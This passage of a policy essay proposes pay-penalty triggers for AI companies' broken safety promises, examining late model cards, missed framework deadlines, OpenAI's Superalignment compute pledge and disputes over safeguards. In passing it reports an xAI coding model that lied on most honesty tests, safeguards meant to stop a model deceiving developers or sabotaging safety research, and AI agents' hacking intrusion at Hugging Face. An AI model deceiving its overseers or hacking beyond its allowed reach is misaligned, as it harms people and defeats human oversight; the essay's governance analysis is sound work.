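A deadline set at first public use is much harder to dodge, but "first public use" needs a careful definition. Kavukcuoglu announced on 25 March that the model was already first on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Members of the public must therefore have used it before the launch. Requiring a model card at that stage would be unreasonable, because it would reveal the model that the site was hiding. First public use should mean the point when the company first offers a model under the model's own name to people who haven't signed up as testers.

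The serious objection to a launch-day deadline is that it may make the reports worse. To meet it, safety staff may rush the tests or spend the last week before launch polishing a document instead of testing the model. A month's grace avoids that. But many people can use a popular model in a month, and the first Gemini card would have met a 30-day deadline while leaving out the cyberattack warning.

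Combining two deadlines would work better. On the day of first public use, the company would publish a short summary with the result of each test for dangerous capabilities, the dates of testing, and the names of outside testers or a written reason for withholding them. The full report would follow within 30 days. If the tests weren't finished by launch day, the company would have to disclose that in the summary, which is useful in itself. Google would have missed the first deadline entirely and the second by four days. The four-day delay hardly deserves a penalty, but the missing summary is more serious because it would have contained the one finding that outsiders could have acted on.

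### Who decides when a card comes out?

In the first card, Google wrote that DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, "made release decisions". The council therefore approved the model's release without a card, and could presumably have required one first. Google did not state in either version of the card, or in the technical report, who decides when a card is published. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute complained that it was unclear which body at DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

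The public record doesn't show what Kavukcuoglu, Doshi or Hassabis decided. Kavukcuoglu announced the launch. Nine days later Doshi explained why the card was missing, but as head of product she may have been explaining somebody else's policy. Hassabis runs the division and should have known about the gap by 9 April at the latest, when Fortune published its article. Learning of it then would not make him responsible for the choice made in March, but he could have ended the delay a week sooner. A committee would want the launch checklist, if there was one, and the name of whoever approved the launch without the card. It would also need its own pay-recovery clause, because the recovery that Rule 10D-1 requires of Alphabet covers only accounting errors.

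Like OpenAI's testers, the people who write the model card shouldn't be the first to face a pay penalty. They depend on test results from one team and approval from another, and lawyers or press officers may hold a finished draft for weeks. The penalty should fall on whoever can delay the launch until the summary is ready, which at Google would be the council or the executive above it.

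## Who answers for a missed framework deadline or an unmet compute pledge?

Google could defend its late model card because the Seoul commitments set no date for one. They did set a date for safety frameworks, which every signatory promised to publish "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text archived by AGORA. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so it is easy to check whether a company kept this promise. OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling superhuman AI is much harder to check, even though it includes a number and a period of years.

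### Who met the Paris deadline

Sixteen organisations signed at Seoul in May 2024. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). The table draws on METR's March 2025 count and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list as of December 2025.

| Signatories | What they had published | Late-disclosure trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | A framework with capability thresholds, by March 2025 | Not met |
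| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | A framework without capability thresholds, by March 2025 | Arguable |
| xAI | A draft in February 2025, a full version in August | Arguable for February, met for May |
| IBM, Samsung | A summary of existing practices (IBM), a framework for AI that runs on devices (Samsung) | Arguable |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Nothing by December 2025 | Met |
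| 01.AI, MiniMax | Nothing by December 2025 | Met |

The first row may be slightly generous, because METR's March list proves only that the documents existed within a few weeks of the summit, and a pay committee would want the exact day. Amazon's file name ends in "final-2-9", which looks like 9 February, the day before the deadline.

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia are arguable cases. The signatories also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and METR found no capability thresholds in these three companies' frameworks. However, the Seoul text allows thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk or the safeguards in place.

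The six signatories with no framework have one possible defence, which is that the commitments cover only "frontier" models. These are models that match or exceed the most advanced, and a smaller developer could argue that it had none. The argument is weak because these companies knew what they were building when they signed, and the promise to publish has no exception. 01.AI and MiniMax could fairly ask for some leniency over a deadline three days away, but not ten months of it.

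There is less evidence for 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June, found that Z.ai still had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a "full" one, so Mistral may have a partial one. Nobody seems to have rechecked the other four since December 2025. Z.ai's case also shows why a board shouldn't rely on a single summary. In November 2025, a table by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, but in its risk governance findings from the same month, the institute reported that it could find none.

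The trigger is less useful for judging what a company published. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, found nine days after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta, even though it had published a framework. The watchdog gave six companies an F, and its best grade was Anthropic's B-. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess the twelve published frameworks, far too many for a pay clause. A clause could reasonably require a final document that covers the company's current models and contains at least one threshold.

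### xAI's draft and the date it set itself

xAI's February 2025 document would have failed that test. It was an eight-page draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development", according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. In the passages that METR quotes, xAI wrote that it "intended" to use certain benchmarks and that these "could" measure the dangers of Grok, its chatbot. METR found no conditions for halting a release.

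In the draft, xAI gave itself three months to finish the framework. The Midas Project noticed in May that the deadline had passed. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, gives the deadline as 10 May. METR's link to the draft is dated 20 February, so the deadline was arguably 20 May, but xAI missed that date too. xAI doesn't appear to have explained the delay publicly.

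In July, with the framework still overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Fortune, 2025).

The full framework published by xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 191 days after the Paris deadline and 102 days after xAI's own. According to METR's comparison with the draft, the new version added conditions for halting a release and arrangements for accountability, but no longer included a schedule for testing.

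Publishing a framework late can also protect a company from the other triggers. The missing-safeguard trigger applies only to protections that a company's framework requires, so it could not have applied to Grok 4 in July, when xAI had no finished framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week after publishing one, xAI released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of cases on an honesty test for which the framework set a limit of 50%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Whoever is right, the dispute could arise only because xAI had published a limit. A penalty for lateness should therefore grow with each model the company releases before publishing its framework.

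xAI has since replaced the framework twice. The version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December was written to comply with California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) put the current version into force on 30 June. It covers four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI also promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's July report called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", but the institute had stopped collecting evidence before the June version took effect.

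The late-disclosure trigger is arguable for the February deadline. METR counted the draft as a published policy, and the Seoul text allows a company's approach to evolve, but The Midas Project thought the draft fell short. The trigger is met for the May deadline, since xAI's documents show the gap. That verdict would change to arguable if the draft's wording turned out to describe a target, like the goals in Anthropic's roadmap.

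xAI cannot win both arguments. If the draft was the promised framework, xAI kept its promise in February and broke a separate one in May. If it wasn't, xAI missed the Paris deadline by more than six months.

### How often would a mechanical trigger fire?

Some reformers might prefer a mechanical trigger, which would apply whenever a checklist shows an unmet promise, without a board's judgment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often this would happen. It splits the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models adversarially or reports their limitations, and scores all 16 signatories, which do not include xAI.

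The researchers used only what companies had disclosed about themselves by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

An average of 53.3% means that 224 of the 480 answers were "no". If each "no" triggered a pay penalty, the average company would have 14 penalties. Every company would have at least one, including five at OpenAI, six at Anthropic, seven at Google and eight at Microsoft.

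This is a rough guide to the number of real breaches, for reasons Wang and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A "no" means they found no public evidence, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish any. The problem is probably worst for the security of model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Companies averaged 17% there, but they have good reasons to keep security measures quiet. Without the three indicators on weight security, 184 of the remaining 432 answers, or 43%, are still failures.

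Other errors favored the companies. Those that made no audio or images passed the watermarking indicators automatically. The researchers also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

The two scorers also disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, almost a quarter, even though they used the same rubric and had no money at stake. An executive who stood to lose a bonus would dispute many more.

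The Paris deadline was much more precise, but the rate still depends on the reading:

| What counts as a missed deadline | Signatories caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No document at all | 6 (30%) |
| The same, plus drafts and partial documents | 9 (45%) |
| The same, plus frameworks without capability thresholds | 12 (60%) |

These rates come from a period when there was no penalty for missing the deadline. With bonuses at stake, most of the six companies would probably have published something, since a poor framework can be written quickly. A mechanical trigger would therefore fire less often than these rates suggest, and would lead some companies to publish worthless documents.

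A penalty that applies to half of all promises would soon become a routine deduction, and boards would either waive it or raise bonuses to make up for it. It makes more sense to use a checklist to open an inquiry, and to reserve automatic penalties for documents that were due by a set date and that the company has plainly not published.

One of the White House indicators covers whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. The researchers looked for signs of adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, although it had made the most specific promise of resources in the industry.

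### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the compute pledge. Near the top, the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The second version, further down, adds "over the next four years" and gives the purpose as solving the problem of superintelligence alignment.

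OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned days later, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere. That month Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

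Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part. Another said it had been there from the start. If so, it can't have been only a punishment for Sutskever.

Farrow and Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

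OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike's public criticism by thanking him and promising to keep improving safety work, but they didn't mention the 20% in the posts Kahn quotes. OpenAI disputed one point in the *New Yorker* account, the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for work that made money.

### What the pledge required

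One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that in July 2023 the company had secured enough chips to do 100 units of work a year. The source's three possible readings would then give very different amounts:

| Reading | Due in each of years 1 to 3 | Due in year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
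| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 or 2 | 17 or 14 | 20 |

The reported 1% to 2% plainly falls short of the pledge under the first reading. It also seems to fall short under the second, but that depends on how fast OpenAI grew, because the pledge was for 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, whereas the reported figure seems to be a share of what it had later. If OpenAI's compute had tripled from 100 units to 300, 1% to 2% would be three to six units, which is about what the second reading requires. The third reading would allow almost any amount in the first three years, and the fourth year doesn't end until July 2027.

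"Secured" is also ambiguous, since it might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. The longer version of the pledge commits compute to the alignment problem rather than to the team, and OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore count alignment research done outside the team and say that the pledge still applied after the team ended.

The natural reading of the pledge, and of the shorter sentence in particular, is still that the new team would get a large share of the company's chips. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", and a pledge that persuades researchers to stay should be interpreted as they reasonably understood it.

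### Why none of the five triggers applies

OpenAI's unmet compute pledge does not meet the missed-approval or late-disclosure triggers, because no approval was missing and the company had promised computing power, not a document. The shortfall did not cause a serious incident either. The missing-safeguard trigger depends on OpenAI's safety framework, which did not exist until December 2023 and did not include the pledge. The flattering GPT-4o update was a reason to widen that clause to any published safety commitment, but the wider clause would still not cover the pledge, because a research budget is neither a test nor a protection for a particular model.

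The false-statement trigger comes closest to applying. The announcement was misleading if whoever approved it already thought the figure unrealistic, as Murati's reported remark might suggest. But the draft clause covers statements about whether the company is complying with its commitments, and the announcement made a new commitment. The clause would apply if an executive had later told the board that the team was getting its 20%, but no such statement has become public.

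A sixth trigger, for resource pledges, could fill the gap. It would be met if:

The pay-penalty trigger is met when the company publicly promises money, staff or computing power for safety work and, for two quarters in a row, either has no written timetable for supplying it or supplies less than the timetable requires.

By Kahn's account, OpenAI's pledge meets this clause because the company had no agreed timetable or way to count the 20%. The verdict is only *arguable* for now because the evidence comes from named and anonymous sources, but OpenAI's quarterly budgets would settle it. The company, rather than the board, would have had to choose one of the three readings in 2023. If it had picked the third, the researchers would have known what they were getting before they agreed to stay.

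The timetable should also measure compute by the work the chips can do rather than in hours. An hour on an old chip does much less work than an hour on a new one, so a company could otherwise deliver every promised hour on old chips. A grace period of two quarters allows for a late delivery of chips or a large training run that uses all the company's compute for a month.

The strongest objection to pay penalties is that companies would stop making such pledges. Some would, and that would be a loss, because even with its small share of compute, the Superalignment team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But a company could still promise 3% of its compute and deliver it, which would have been more than the team reportedly received.

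### Who owns the promise?

It would be perverse to hold the people who made the compute pledge responsible for its breach, though they are the obvious candidates. The Superalignment announcement lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors, and their team was the one that didn't get the promised compute. Leike asked for the chips and resigned when he didn't get them, so a clause that cut his pay would punish the person who tried hardest to make OpenAI keep its word.

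The people who controlled the chips are better candidates to answer for the unmet compute pledge. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team that its requests had been denied, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn. McGrew may only have passed on the news. Murati could say that she never agreed to the 20% figure, in which case whoever published it without her agreement is partly at fault. According to the *New Yorker*, Altman had pushed for an in-house team that spring. As chief executive, he could have settled the argument either way. No public account shows who approved the 20%.

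The Paris deadline raises the same difficulty, because the Seoul text lists organisations and no individuals. The signatories promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping the commitments, but they didn't have to publish the names. In its June 2026 framework, xAI describes "risk owners" who watch for dangers and incidents, but it doesn't make them responsible for publishing the framework. It is still unknown who was meant to finish the draft by 10 May 2025.

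A pay plan could settle who answers for a public safety promise before the company makes it. One executive would accept responsibility for each promise in writing, and the board would keep a list of the promises and who is responsible for each. The executive must control whatever the promise requires, so the head of a research team could not be responsible for a pledge of chips that someone else allocates. The chief executive would answer for any promise nobody had accepted. At xAI that is Elon Musk, who also has the most say over pay there, so the rule would have little effect without an independent board.

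Making the chief executive the default owner can be unfair in a large company. Samsung's chief executive oversees phones, televisions and memory chips, and may never have heard of a safety framework. But he can avoid the risk by finding someone to accept responsibility for the promise, which is what the rule is meant to encourage.

The signature would matter most before the announcement. If OpenAI had needed Murati's signature in July 2023, and she did think the 20% pledge was unrealistic, she would have had a strong reason to refuse. OpenAI would then have had to promise less, find the chips or let Altman sign instead.

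A pledge's owner may also leave before it is fulfilled. Murati left OpenAI in 2024, less than halfway through the four years the compute pledge was meant to cover. Her successor should have a month to accept the pledge or tell the board in writing why it can't be kept. Until then, responsibility should return to the chief executive. Murati would remain answerable for the quarters when she owned the pledge.

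## What if the company disputes or rewrites the commitment?

An executive who signed for a safety promise can still keep a full bonus if the company later says the promise was narrower than it looked, or removes it from the policy. In February 2026, OpenAI told critics they had missed a condition in a rule in its Preparedness Framework. The same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing a model if it could not supply the safeguards the model needed.

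### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove the bottlenecks that keep hacking operations small. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, it succeeded in 80% of a set of attacks on simulated networks, against about 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it applied the rating as a precaution, because it wasn't certain the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

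Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model rated High without safeguards. As safeguards against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and required heavy users of the riskier functions to prove their identity.

The Midas Project said that a different set of safeguards was missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework also requires protection against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. In July, Fortune (2026) described these as safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The rule covers internal use because a company's staff give a coding model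 access to valuable systems, including the code for the next model.

OpenAI answered in a note near the end of the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High model used internally needed these safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. It said future versions of the framework would make this clearer.

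The condition is sensible, because a model that hacks well but loses track of its plan after an hour probably couldn't sabotage a research programme. But the dispute is about whether OpenAI had written the condition down, and OpenAI's promise to make it more explicit suggests that a reader could not easily find it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, reported that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote the same. All of these people were already critics of OpenAI, but the text is public and anyone can check it.

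Even under OpenAI's own reading of the commitment, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test and relied on proxies. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

The security company Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, supports that judgment. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios and failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI itself wrote, in the card's section on simulated networks, that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

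OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy without a test that could rule it out. If it had treated both abilities the same way, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards under its own reading of the commitment.

There is little dispute that OpenAI's safeguards fell short of the rule, if the rule applied. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

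The missing-safeguard trigger is therefore *arguable*, and the verdict depends almost entirely on how the commitment's wording is read. The case for the false-statement trigger is weaker. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law, which is an opinion, and the public could read the disputed note. The system card's introduction is slightly harder to defend, because it said the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards" without mentioning that OpenAI had left one set out. That statement is also arguable, since it is true under OpenAI's reading of the commitment but false under its critics' reading.

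### What California's SB 53 requires

The dispute had legal consequences because SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, had taken effect five weeks earlier. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are doing so. Companies mostly decide what their frameworks contain. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged breach was embarrassing given how little the law requires.

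According to the National Law Review, a company must review its framework at least once a year and publish an updated version within 30 days of a material change. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Gallagher points out that OpenAI was worth $730 billion at the time. Relative to that value, a $1 million fine is like a 14-cent fine for someone with $100,000 in savings, while most executives would notice a $1 million pay penalty.

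SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their strictest promises out of the document it covers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI did something similar with its Frontier Governance Framework, and described its older Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). A pay clause that covered only the legally required document would miss most of what these two companies have promised.

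Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised in its legally required document to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control.

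It would be odd to omit twelve ratings by accident, and OpenAI's published answer doesn't explain why they are missing. It is still only arguable that the missing-safeguard trigger applies, because OpenAI may have assigned the ratings without publishing them. If so, its records would show that immediately, and the remaining complaint would be about disclosure.

### What the state has done so far

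The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. No public action over that model seems to have followed by early December.

The state did act on later events, opening a formal investigation into the intrusion at Hugging Face in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the investigation.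 Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported no reply from the company, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 may have been too narrow. State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

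A pay committee shouldn't wait for a regulator to settle what a safety promise means. Ten months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the only public interpretations of the disputed sentence came from OpenAI and its critics. If OpenAI paid bonuses in the spring, by then it had probably paid any that were due for that launch.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to halt work on a model if it could not provide the safeguards that the model's abilities required, regardless of what competitors were doing. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

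Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful companies end up with the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it first made the promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so everyone involved had an incentive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

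Karnofsky's point is also the best objection to the missing-safeguard trigger. If executives lose pay when a model crosses a threshold without safeguards, they have a personal as well as a commercial reason to decide that it hasn't crossed. A pay plan can reduce this problem by leaving that decision to people not involved in the launch, ideally with outside testers, and by penalising a dishonest finding more heavily than a missing safeguard. It can't remove the problem, because those people may hold shares too.

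Critics had expected something like version 3.0. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. Kaplan's view is similar, but the two disagree about the remedy. Gallagher wants outsiders to write and check the rules, as an independent board writes accounting standards.

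On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

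The statement is good evidence that many informed people think the change was wrong, but not that Anthropic broke a rule. The missing-safeguard trigger is not met, because Anthropic replaced the rule openly and nobody has publicly identified a model that it developed in breach of the old one. The false-statement trigger isn't met either, because a sincere promise doesn't become a lie when the company later withdraws it. That verdict would change if records showed that Anthropic's leaders had already planned to abandon the pause while still advertising it to recruits or governments.

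### A late test and a late change to the security rules

Anthropic has also reported its own lapses, which few companies do. In October 2024, when it published the second version of its policy, it described its first review of its compliance with the original. It had finished one set of tests three days late. It had been unclear how to record changes to some placeholder tests, and in other tests, standard techniques might have improved the model's performance slightly. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests.

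The late tests meet the missing-safeguard trigger. Anthropic admitted using a model for three days without a test that its framework already required. It is debatable whether the placeholder tests meet the trigger. The weaker techniques don't meet it, because the policy did not prescribe how to run the tests.

A sensible board wouldn't dock anyone's pay for the three days, particularly since the staff responsible would have looked better if they had rushed. The larger risk is that a pay clause would discourage companies from reviewing their own compliance. Anthropic found these lapses only because it did such a review, and a company that never checked would have had nothing to admit. The clause should require the committee to sharply reduce the penalty for anyone who reports a breach before others find it. Anthropic already has a policy for staff to report noncompliance, so the committee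 would have dated reports to work from. The reduction shouldn't apply to someone who knowingly broke a serious rule and confessed the day before a newspaper published the story.

A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to excuse. It was about to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, which include security against theft of the model's weights. Eight days before the 22 May launch, it put into force a new version of the policy that no longer required ASL-3 security to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

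Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement just before it has to meet it. He noted that Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Anthropic had also applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. But people with access to the weights are an obvious theft risk, so "minor" seems to understate the change.

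The missing-safeguard trigger is not met under the text in force on launch day. Whether it is met under the earlier text is debatable, because outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's defences would have satisfied the old rule. Anthropic may have changed the rule because it couldn't comply, or because it thought no company could meet the old wording. The false-statement trigger is not met, because Anthropic published the new version and listed it in the changelog.

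### Whose reading should count?

A pay plan needs a rule for when the meaning of a commitment is disputed. The rule could follow the company's reading, a reading the company recorded in advance, or the plain reading, which is what an informed person would understand from the published text alone.

xAI and Google have also had similar disputes. xAI's was about whether its limit on lying applied to a coding model that exceeded it. Google's, which Gallagher describes, concerns Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode of Gemini 3. Google's framework promises new tests after "a material increase in performance". After a February 2026 update, Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

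A Google spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests of that model covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and The Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. If so, the first answer was misleading, and one could argue that the false-statement trigger applies too.

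The table applies each rule to the missing-safeguard trigger. The last column assumes nobody recorded a narrower reading beforehand, so the plain reading applies.

| Dispute | Company's reading | Plain reading | Reading recorded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards | Not met | Met | Met |
| OpenAI's missing risk ratings | Not met | Arguable | Arguable |
| xAI's coding model over the limit on lying | Not met | Met | Met |
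| Gemini Deep Think without published new tests | Not met | Arguable | Arguable |

If the company's own reading of a commitment decides whether it was broken, almost nobody will lose pay. Companies don't usually announce that they have broken their own rules, and they can nearly always find a reading under which they haven't. The one argument for this rule is that the company knows what its drafters meant, but OpenAI's drafters could have written what they meant, and everyone else had to rely on the text.

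The plain reading is much better, and contract law supports it, since courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. But criminal courts tend to resolve real doubt about a law in favour of the accused. A pay penalty resembles both cases. The company wrote the promise, but the person who loses the money may have had no part in drafting it and may have asked a lawyer what it meant. It is probably fairest to use the plain reading to decide whether there was a breach, but spare anyone who honestly relied on advice that the promise didn't apply. The person who gave that advice, or who asked for it to come out a certain way, should not get the same protection.

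The company would prevent much of the argument if, before it starts testing a model, it sent the board's safety committee a short note explaining how it interprets any rule it thinks is unclear. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to write something like this: "We will use this model widely inside the company without the misalignment safeguards, because we believe it lacks long-range autonomy, which we can't yet test reliably." A director who read that in December could have asked what the belief was based on.

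The company has to write the note before testing, not just before launch. OpenAI published its interpretation of the commitment on launch day, when it already knew the test results and had a product ready to release. Some doubts about what a commitment means will only appear during testing. The company should be able to add a note then, but someone with no stake in the launch date should approve it.

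Lawyers might respond by attaching 40 narrow readings of the commitment to every model. The committee would at least see the loopholes together and early, and could reject them. If it approved all 40 without discussion, it would struggle to explain why later.

### Which version of the text should count?

OpenAI released o3 the day after it replaced its framework, so the clause proposed for that case used the rules in force when testing began. Anthropic's change to its security standard shows that this date may be too late. Anthropic could well have been testing Opus 4 for weeks before the change, but a company that plans ahead can amend its policy the day before testing starts. A stricter rule would judge each model by the text in force when work on it began, or by a later text if that one is stricter.

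| Release | Text at launch | Text when work on the model began |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Not met | Arguable |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Not met | Arguable |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Not met | Not met |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Arguable | Arguable |
| Anthropic models begun before version 3.0 and released after it | Not met | Not met |

The stricter rule changes only two of the five verdicts, and only from "not met" to "arguable". That may be about right, because a pay committee would have to examine cases in which a company relaxed a rule when a model was nearly ready, but the rule would not decide them in advance. The verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex stays the same because OpenAI did not change the framework, although the rule would stop its February note from counting as an amendment. Grok 4 does not meet the trigger under either rule because xAI had only a draft framework.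 The old promise to pause would still have applied to the Anthropic models, so the verdict in the last row depends on the absence of any public sign that one of them needed safeguards the company lacked.

It isn't obvious when work on a model begins. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, combined abilities from two earlier models, and a company seeking leniency could claim that work on such a model started at almost any time. The simplest fix is for the company to log a start date when it first allocates computing power to a model's training run, and to tell the safety committee within a week. An update to an existing model would count as a new model if it got its own name or its own safety report.

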